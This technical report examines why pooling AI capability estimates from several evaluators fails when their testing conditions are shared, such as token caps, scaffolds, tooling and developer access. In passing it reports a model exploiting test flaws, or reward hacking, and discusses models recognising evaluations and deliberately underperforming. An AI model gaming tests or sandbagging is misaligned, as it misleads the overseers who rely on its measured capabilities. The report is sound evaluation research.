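# Correlated under-elicitation across AI evaluators and why pooling does not remove it

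## What a pooled capability estimate is and what it assumes

A pooled capability estimate is a single figure for what an AI model can do, which an analyst gets by combining the results of several organisations that have tested the same model. This report calls these organisations evaluators, and never uses the word for a model that grades another model's answers. Some evaluators are AI developers, some are government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and some are independent, such as the non-profit METR. The estimate matters because many developers have committed to using capability measurements to determine which safeguards a model needs (Kwa, West et al., *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025).

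One evaluator's result is usually a rough measurement. METR, for example, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR (2026) gave a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities that bear on AI research as getting harder to measure. Combining several evaluators' results should narrow such intervals, but whether it also brings the estimate closer to the truth depends on what kind of errors the evaluators make.

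### A failed attempt

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to repair a faulty program, a job that would take a skilled engineer four hours. The model cannot do this in one reply, so the evaluator runs it in a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in steps. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, to one million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The model reproduces the fault, rules out two explanations and is halfway through testing another when the budget runs out. The scaffold ends the attempt and the evaluator records a failure, although the model would have finished the job with three million tokens.

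The record is accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model cannot repair the program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. Budgets also vary widely between tests. By the paper's estimate, evaluators commonly allow about 1 million tokens per attempt on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and up to about 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

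An attempt that hits the token budget may still have failed for another reason. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes a joint testing exercise, examined how often too small a budget was the direct cause of failure. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, a much larger budget barely improved the success rate of one of the models. That model may have spent its tokens without making progress. To find out whether the budget caused a failure, an evaluator has to run the task again with more tokens.

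The budget is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several others: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, also counts. Under-elicitation occurs when a model does worse on a test than it would with the level of effort the question is about.

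Evaluators take precautions against under-elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs of each task in a larger test set, up to a token and time limit, and afterwards check whether the model had enough tokens. They also look for reward hacks, in which the model succeeds by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. These checks can catch an attempt that stopped too early, but they cannot show what the model would have achieved with a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

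### Capability at a stated level of effort

The definition of under-elicitation refers to "the level of effort the question is about", so an analyst has to fix that level before combining estimates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a usable standard. It defines elicitation as finding the score that a model could likely reach with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement covers fine-tuning, prompting techniques and more computation when the model is used.

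A model's full capability is a poor target for an estimate because, as Shah and colleagues point out, its performance can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves that a model has a capability but a failure does not prove that it lacks one, and that nobody has a principled method for telling whether elicitation is optimal. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error, in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team tried a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Scores on that benchmark cannot exceed 100%, but time horizon has no ceiling, so the "full"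 time horizon an analyst is trying to estimate can rise with every new technique.

Tying the target to an actor solves this but requires describing the actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which ties the resources for elicitation to those available to the actors in its threat models. The reviewers credited the developer for this connection but asked what those resources were. The question is fair because malicious actors differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power. Shah and colleagues consider using more effort than any likely attacker would, to be safe, but judge this probably too conservative and leave open how much effort is appropriate.

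An actor-based target also suits some questions better than others. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse by people, only the capabilities that people can elicit matter. For a system that pursues its own aims, the comparison with a human attacker may set the level too low, because the system might use abilities that no human evaluator has elicited. An analyst worried about such a system needs a different stated level and should not reuse a pooled estimate made for the misuse question.

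Once the level is fixed, θ denotes the model's capability at that level. Two evaluators who aim at different levels are measuring different θs, and the average of their results estimates neither. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a function of computation instead of as one number. This would help with pooling because the analyst could read each evaluator's curve at the same budget, provided the curve extends that far.

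### Why time horizons belong on a logarithmic scale

To compute a time horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

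This calculation uses logarithms from the start. Kwa and colleagues fit success against the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. They also describe progress in doublings, reporting that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. On a log2 scale, each doubling adds one unit, so horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 0, 1 and 2.

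The errors are also more symmetric on this scale. METR puts its historical error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, which is one doubling up and one down. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wider and, in hours, very lopsided, extending 3.0 hours below the estimate and 15.6 above it. In doublings, it extends 1.4 below and 2.1 above, which is still uneven, but a bell curve is now a plausible rough description.

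A doubling in human time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Treating doublings as equal steps is therefore riskier when pooling horizons of a few minutes than when pooling horizons above half an hour.

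The 80% horizon also depends on performance on long tasks, because METR fits the curve with two parameters, too few to fit its upper and lower parts separately. Better performance on tasks so long that the model succeeds only 20% of the time can therefore lower the 80% horizon. Two evaluators could report different 80% horizons just because they used different mixes of long and short tasks.

### How pooling works

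Suppose two evaluators report horizons of 2 and 4 hours for the same model, or 1 and 2 in log2 hours. The simple average of the log values is 1.5, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes.

Suppose the 2-hour result has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, and the 4-hour result, which comes from fewer tasks, has a standard error of 1.0. A precision-weighted average weights each result by one over its squared standard error. The weights are then 4 and 1, and the pooled value falls to 1.2, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. This calculation is correct if the two results differ only by chance.

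Often it does not. One evaluator may have a better scaffold, or may have chosen a prompt that happens to suit the model badly, and no number of extra tasks would cure that. A hierarchical model, also known as a random-effects model, makes room for such differences. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (2024) credits it to work by DerSimonian and Laird in 1986, and it is a standard tool for combining medical trials. In the notation used here,

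yᵢ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢ

where yᵢ is the result of evaluator i, θ is the true value, bᵢ is the evaluator-specific error and eᵢ is the sampling error. The sampling error comes from the finite number of tasks and attempts and has standard deviation σ, which an evaluator can estimate from its own data. The evaluator-specific error is systematic: it would remain if the same evaluator ran a thousand more tasks in the same way. Its standard deviation across evaluators is τ, and one evaluator's data cannot reveal it, because it shows only in how far evaluators disagree beyond what chance would explain.

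The weights are now 1/(σ² + τ²), the form given in *Evaluating Meta-Regression Techniques* (2025). With τ = 0.5, the two evaluators get weights of 2 and 0.8, and the pooled value is 1.29, or about 2 hours 26 minutes. The more precise result has less of an advantage than before, as it should, because making a test larger does not correct the error from a poor scaffold. If τ is zero, there are no evaluator-specific errors and the pooled value is again the precision-weighted average, a special case described in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017).

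### The assumption about evaluators' errors

The model needs the evaluator-specific errors to average zero and to be independent of one another. Neither requirement is a technicality.

In medicine, a trial's result can differ from the average without being in error. Trials enrol different patients, each trial can have its own true effect, and the pooled value is the average of those effects, as *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part I* (2025) explains. Evaluators of an AI model, however, are all measuring the same model, which has only one true value at a stated level of effort. The pooled value estimates what evaluators of this sort would report on average. It estimates θ only if those who fall short are balanced by others who overshoot. Some do overshoot, for instance by missing a reward hack or putting in more effort than the stated actor would. But the analyst has to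 assume this balance, and the spread of the results cannot confirm it.

Independence means that a low estimate from one evaluator is no reason to expect a low estimate from the next. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) describes independence among results as a key assumption of most meta-analytic models. When a single study contributes several results, the standard remedy is to add further random effects to the model, as *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) does. That would suit an evaluator who reports on three benchmarks, but it does not by itself help when six separate evaluators all stop their attempts at one million tokens, because their errors are in the same direction and their average is biased that way too.

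Sampling errors can be dependent too. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in time horizons were highly correlated between models, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises the estimate for every model that attempts them. Evaluators who use the same tasks would have correlated errors for the same reason. The bell-curve shape usually assumed for bᵢ matters less, since estimates of the average are fairly robust to errors in that shape.

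### Six evaluators and one model

Later sections return to the following invented example. Six evaluators estimate the 80% time horizon of one model. The target is the horizon that a motivated, well-resourced actor could get the model to reach.

| Evaluator (invented) | 80% time horizon | In log2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 minutes | 0.05 |
| B | 82 minutes | 0.45 |
| C | 104 minutes | 0.80 |
| D | 138 minutes | 1.20 |
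| E | 176 minutes | 1.55 |
| F | 232 minutes | 1.95 |

Each evaluator has σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 doublings. The σ value corresponds to METR's error bars of roughly a factor of two, though METR was describing horizons in general and says the error bars are worse for recent models. The τ value is not based on a measurement, and it means that a typical evaluator's systematic error multiplies or divides the horizon by about 1.4.

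Since all six have the same σ and τ, they get equal weight, and every method above gives a pooled value of 1.0 in log2 hours, or 2 hours. Averaging the minutes directly would give 2 hours 12 minutes, because long horizons affect the average more than short ones on the ordinary scale.

The uncertainty does depend on the method. A single evaluator's variance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings, so one evaluator who reported 2 hours would have a 95% interval from about 46 minutes to 5 hours 14 minutes. With six evaluators, the random-effects model divides the variance by six, which reduces the standard error to 0.29 and narrows the interval to between 1 hour 21 minutes and 2 hours 58 minutes. An analyst who left out τ would report a standard error of 0.20. These figures treat τ as known, and having to estimate it from only six results would widen the interval. Under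 the same model, 24 evaluators would reduce the standard error to 0.14, and it would approach zero as more were added.

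## Finding out which testing conditions evaluators share

In the invented example, the interval around the pooled estimate narrows with each added evaluator because the statistical model treats their errors as independent. An analyst can examine that assumption by tabulating how each evaluator tested the AI model, with one row per evaluator and one column per condition that might lower a result.

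The scaffold column should give the version as well as the name. The table then lists the token budget and any limit on turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the result it gets back. Another column records the prompt and how many answers the model may submit per attempt. For access, the analyst notes whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, whether it could fine-tune the model, and whether it had a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The last column gives the number of days the evaluator had.

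| Evaluator (invented) | Scaffold | Token cap; turn limit | Prompt; submissions | Helpful-only / visible reasoning / fine-tuning | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple loop | 1 million; none | Default; 1 | No / no / no | 6 |
| B | Planner and raters | 1 million; 200 | Own; 1 | Yes / yes / no | 12 |
| C | Simple loop | 1 million; none | Default; 1 | No / no / no | Not stated |
| D | Simple loop | 1 million; none | Not stated; 1 | Yes / no / no | 9 |
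| E | Planner and raters | 1 million; none | Own; 1 | No / yes / no | 10 |
| F | Simple loop | 1 million; none | Own; 3 | Yes / yes / no | 14 |

A, C, D and F use one scaffold, and B and E use another. But all six evaluators stop at one million tokens, so a repair job that takes three million fails in both groups. None of the six could fine-tune the model either. Someone who looked only at the scaffold column would miss these shared limits and might expect the two groups' errors to be independent.

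An analyst could not detect this from the results. Both scaffold groups average exactly 1.0 in log2 hours, which would happen if neither scaffold reduced the measured horizons or if both reduced them equally. The comparison also has little statistical power. With σ and τ at 0.5, the difference between a group of four and a group of two has a standard error of 0.61 doublings, so one scaffold could produce horizons 2.3 times as long as the other without the difference being statistically significant.

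### Common software

Much of the overlap in evaluators' testing conditions comes from shared software. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, a free toolkit for running and scoring tests of AI models. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, other government institutions have adopted it, and a member of METR's technical staff calls it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, as it explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. UK AISI reports that other safety institutes and AI developers have contributed code, so a developer's in-house tests may run on Inspect too.

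Evaluators who all use Inspect may still use different scaffolds, because Inspect lets them write their own agents. It also includes a ready-made agent based on a design called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. UK AISI's documentation page *ReAct Agent* recommends this agent as a baseline for judging more complex ones, and warns that it can be surprisingly hard to tune those to do better. An evaluator who keeps the default settings gets a standard prompt, a single submission, and a rule that ends the run once the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) is full.

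Two rows of the table can both list "ReAct" and still describe quite different tests. McFadyen and colleagues used a ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect for their main experiment, but allowed up to 999 submissions and had the model summarise its earlier work when the context grew too long. So the table needs separate columns for scaffold and submissions.

METR's move from Vivaria, a framework it built in 2023, to Inspect illustrates how a common tool can turn a difference between evaluators into a shared error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models under both frameworks on the same tasks, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR took this as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The effect was small, and it nearly vanished when METR ran three models on a newer set of tasks. Still, an effect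 like this would appear as disagreement between an evaluator using Vivaria and one using Inspect, but comparing their results cannot reveal it once both use Inspect.

The field is deliberately converging on common testing tools and methods. Apollo Research had found it painful to convert its tests to its partners' frameworks and hoped that others would adopt Inspect as the standard for sharing them. The AI Security Institute has standardised elicitation experiments across its own teams and wants common tools and shared norms for the whole field. This helps when comparing models, since an error that affects both equally cancels out of the difference, but the error remains in an estimate of a single model's capability.

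The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) standardises the scaffolds as well. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HAL's organisers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, testing nine models on nine benchmarks. A model's coding and web-browsing scores from HAL are two results from one evaluator. The organisers had to withdraw one scaffold in December 2025 because it leaked data. Such leaks tend to raise scores, so a shared scaffold can cause overestimates as well as underestimates.

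### Where token budgets come from

An evaluator who wants to compare a new score with published ones has good reason to use the same token budget. McFadyen and colleagues put the usual budget at 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and at 16,000 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The usual FrontierMath budget is already ten times what an earlier scaffold for it allowed.

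A budget can also stay in use after the reason for it no longer holds. METR once capped attempts at two million tokens. In reply to a reader's question, Sato explained that METR staff had chosen a limit high enough not to constrain the models, but that the choice was "possibly outdated by now". By November 2025 METR was allowing 32 million tokens per attempt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. An evaluator who had copied the old limit would have had to notice the change and adopt the new one.

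Cost has the same effect. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 on a leading model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that repeating HAL's whole set of tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators with limited money have to cut tokens, repeats or tasks, and public safety institutes are among those under pressure to do so.

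A shared budget can be hard to spot because some evaluators cap tokens while others cap turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted published limits to tokens by counting how many their own runs had used when each limit would have stopped them. They found that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, came to about 7.3 million. An evaluator with a 250-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro therefore belongs in the same group as one with a 16-million-token cap, even though their reports state different limits. The conversion is only approximate because it depends on the model and the scaffold.

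### Access and testing time

Outside evaluators usually get a new model late. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) reports that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version of the model shortly before its public release.

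METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second version on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that version and that the tests should ideally be rerun. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Apollo Research received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, according to the system card (the developer's own report on a model) that Ivanov quotes.

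METR's usual routine alone can fill a ten-day window, leaving hardly any time to build a scaffold for the new model. Evaluators under that pressure will mostly reuse the scaffolds they already have. If they all reuse the same ready-made agent, short windows make their scaffolds more alike as well as less suited to the model.

The developer is also a source of error that evaluators share. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drastically, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. If a developer gave several evaluators the same assurance but had forgotten a technique, they would all miss it. A bug in the version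 they all receive would also affect all their results.

Access has improved since. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave METR more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for embedded evaluations with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Better access should reduce under-elicitation, but if all four assessors work under similar terms, their results will all lack whatever those terms exclude.

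Different names on the reports are therefore poor evidence that the evaluations were independent. UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research are separate organisations, but they can run the same toolkit on the same version of a model in the same fortnight. Evaluators sometimes share evidence too. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, was not far beyond its rivals, it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An analyst who pooled METR's judgement with OpenAI's would count those scores twice.

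A familiar test format could also lower every result at once if a model recognised it and deliberately underperformed. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be able to identify METR's tasks fairly easily. It found no sign of this underperformance in the 81 transcripts it examined, though it called its evidence weak. Reading transcripts may not rule out deliberate underperformance, because Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without mentioning it, according to the system card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. Evaluators who use the same format would share this error, so their agreement would not be evidence against it.

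### When a shared condition lowers results

A filled-in table shows that evaluators share a condition, but not that the condition lowers their results or lowers them all by the same amount.

A shared testing condition can be harmless. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a cap of eight million tokens both in METR's ReAct scaffold and in Claude Code, the coding scaffold that Anthropic makes for its own models. The two scaffolds performed about the same, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of the resampled datasets. The cap could still have been holding both back equally, so METR ran Claude Code again with 32 million tokens. By a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed. The cap seems to have had little effect on this model's performance on these tasks, but a cap can matter a great deal elsewhere, as it does on FrontierMath.

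When a token cap does limit a run, it may limit some scaffolds more than others. METR's other main scaffold, Triframe, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. These steps use extra tokens, so Triframe is likely to take fewer actions than ReAct under the same cap. When a restriction in OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR raised the token budget.

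In the invented table, B and E use a Triframe-type scaffold, so the one-million-token cap probably lowers their results more than those of the other four. Suppose it lowers the results of A, C, D and F by half a doubling and those of B and E by a whole one. The shared shortfall, meaning the part of under-elicitation common to all evaluators who work under the same condition, is then half a doubling. The extra half-doubling for B and E would show up as a gap between the scaffold groups, unless something else offset it. An analyst might attribute that gap to the scaffold alone, when the cause was the scaffold and the cap in combination.

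Evidence about one model may not apply to another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If every evaluator used ReAct, their results could noticeably understate GPT-5's capabilities without understating Claude Opus 4.5's at all.

### When a report omits its settings

Many cells will stay empty at first. Leaderboards often give a score without the scaffold, prompt or random seed behind it, and careful evaluators leave gaps too. For example, in its short post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists its access in detail: the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide from OpenAI to setting up its Codex scaffold for outside assessors. The post doesn't give the token budget or the number of days.

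When a model cheats, the rule for scoring those attempts deserves its own column in a comparison of evaluators' testing conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement. Two evaluators who both count such attempts as failures will agree more closely than their evidence warrants.

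To fill a gap, an analyst can check the evaluator's other publications for its usual settings, then ask the evaluator. If neither works, the analyst should enter "unknown" and assume that the evaluator probably shares the most common value in that column. In the invented table, D does not state its prompt but uses the same scaffold as A and C, which both kept the default prompt. The analyst therefore groups D with them and marks the entry as an assumption.

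The assumption can be wrong, since D may have spent a week on an excellent prompt and never mentioned it. But evaluators who go to unusual lengths generally have a reason to say so, whereas a default is easy to leave out because nobody chose it. Wrongly treating D's prompt as shared is also the safer mistake, because it makes the pooled interval wider than necessary. Treating the prompt as independent when it is shared makes the interval too narrow, and a developer deciding which safeguards a model needs could then rule out a level of capability that the model has.

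## How much shared testing conditions lower measured capability

To measure how much a testing condition lowers results, an evaluator has to change only that condition. Published results from different evaluators rarely isolate one condition, because their tests usually differ in several ways at once. In 2026, however, researchers ran controlled experiments on token budgets, scaffolds and the number of answers a model may submit. Most measured success on a benchmark in percentage points, but a few measured time horizons, the quantity the six invented evaluators are estimating.

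### Token budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the broadest experiment in June 2026. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven. In the main part, the researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, using the same simple ReAct-style scaffold for all of them. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the researchers reused results that AISI had collected under similar rules.

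Every attempt had a large token budget. The researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it reached its best score, then calculated what the score would have been at any smaller budget. The scores at large and small budgets therefore come from the same attempts, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. The method may overstate how much a small budget lowers the score, because a model that knows it is short of tokens can work faster or submit what it has.

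| Benchmark | Typical budget → extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Spread across models | Gain per doubling of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | ±11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | ±10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | ±1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | ±0.3 | 0.3 |
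| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | ±0.4 | 0.03 |

Three of the five benchmarks gained little from a larger budget, but the gains are not directly comparable because the budgets grew by different factors. The increase was less than half a doubling on TerminalBench and more than six doublings on Humanity's Last Exam. Per doubling, shown in the last column, the gain on TerminalBench comes close to that on FrontierMath. All six models were also still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the 10-million-token cap. HealthBench is insensitive to the budget, since a 625-fold increase added only 0.3 points.

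The gain from raising a limit also depends on the starting point. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the table starts from the most generous limits in published tests, so an evaluator with a tighter limit has more to gain. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. The six invented evaluators all stop at 1 million tokens. If they were using SWE-Bench Pro, the 0.3 points in the table would badly understate how much their cap lowers their scores.

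The spread across models is nearly as large as the average gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, so the same cap lowers some models' scores far more than others'. Part of the difference is generational. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain, however, because the researchers used only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The Humanity's Last Exam estimate is more reliable because it is based on 100 questions.

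A token budget that was ample for the tasks an older model could solve may be too small for the tasks that only its successor can solve, even if the successor uses fewer tokens per solved task. McFadyen and colleagues compared tokens per solved task on six benchmarks, and newer models used fewer on four of them. Newer models also solved more tasks on all six, and on several benchmarks the newly solved tasks were mostly hard ones.

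### One answer or several

Most published tests give a model one chance to answer. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 descriptions of how organisations had run these tests and found that 46% did not disclose the number of submissions. The rest usually reported one. Even evaluators with different budgets are therefore likely to share the single-submission condition.

To measure the effect of allowing only one submission, the researchers let models submit many times, but ended an attempt early if the model kept repeating the same answer. They then compared the success rate of the first submission with the share of attempts in which any submission was correct. The gain was 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Extra submissions helped a great deal on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, even though extra tokens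 had barely helped there. An analyst shouldn't add these gains to the gains from larger token budgets, because a model spends part of a larger budget on further submissions.

How much of this gain belongs in the estimate depends on whether people using the model for the task being estimated can check its answers. Repeated submission added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Someone attacking a computer system can see whether an exploit worked, and a programmer can run tests, but someone who asks a model an open research question often has no way to check the answer.

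Even the figures without feedback use lenient scoring, because they count an attempt as a success if any submission was correct, although a user would not know which one to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A one-submission rule contributes to under-elicitation if the stated actor can easily check answers; otherwise, much of the measured gain is not part of the capability being estimated.

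In the invented table, F allows three submissions and the other five evaluators allow one. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions captured 90% of the total gain, while Humanity's Last Exam needed 12 or 13. F would therefore recover most of what the others lose on some tasks. An analyst would see F disagree with the rest and might treat it as an outlier, even though the submission limit affected F's result the least.

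Newer models tended to gain less than older ones from repeated submission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they got more tasks right the first time. On HealthBench, they gained somewhat more. These trends are weak because each benchmark had only six models.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Effects in percentage points are hard to compare with an estimate in doublings, but AISI also measured how the token budget changes the 80% time horizon on its narrow cybersecurity tasks, which are self-contained hacking challenges. At the current frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, or 2.6 doublings. Pooling the six invented evaluators gave a standard error of 0.29 doublings, so a shared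 shortfall of 2.8 doublings would be almost ten times as large.

The effect is this large because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful attempt with the time a skilled human would take, for each of 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software engineering tasks. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two domains. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning, found a steeper relationship, in which a tenfold increase in the time horizon went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

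A fixed token cap does not affect short tasks but stops work on long ones. An extreme case is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Six evaluators using a 10-million-token cap would all have reported that no model could complete it, and they would have agreed because of the cap.

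The same mechanism distorts trends. Suppose a model needs one million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and every evaluator stops at 2.5 million tokens. If a model can handle one-hour tasks, its horizon is measured correctly. A year later, a new model can handle eight-hour tasks, but it runs out of tokens on anything longer than two and a half hours. The true horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months, but the measured horizon has grown by only 1.3 doublings, or one every nine months. In practice, tasks of the same length need different numbers of tokens, so the cut-off is less sharp and measured horizons keep rising, but too slowly.

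AISI saw this distortion in its own data, where the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months, although the 60% and 4.7-month estimates cover different periods. Comparing two models doesn't remove this error, because the token cap lowers the newer model's measured capability more.

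The token cap can't have been the only thing limiting the models. If the tokens a task needs rise no faster than the time it takes a human, a budget 20 times larger should let models complete tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. AISI calls its horizon figures rough, and they apply to narrow hacking tasks, where a model can usually check its own progress.

AISI, working with the security company Irregular, had reported the first signs of this in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran some of its own private tasks with unusually large limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while models from before November 2025 gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million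 tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate.

A motivated attacker could easily afford such budgets. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay much more because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. A budget that is expensive across a whole test suite may therefore be far below what the attacker would spend on one target.

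The March, June and July publications are less independent than they look, because all three come from AISI and the June study reuses cybersecurity results that AISI collected earlier. Irregular's tasks are the main outside support for the cybersecurity finding, but AISI warns that the samples were too small to give precise success rates.

### When more tokens change little

By contrast, quadrupling METR's cap of 8 million tokens barely changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. In March, AISI treated METR's results as a sign that its own finding might not extend to all software engineering. But both can be right, because if an hour-long task takes a few million tokens, a cap of 8 million is enough for most tasks that a model with a horizon of a few hours can do. The cap would start to limit the model's successors as they took on longer tasks.

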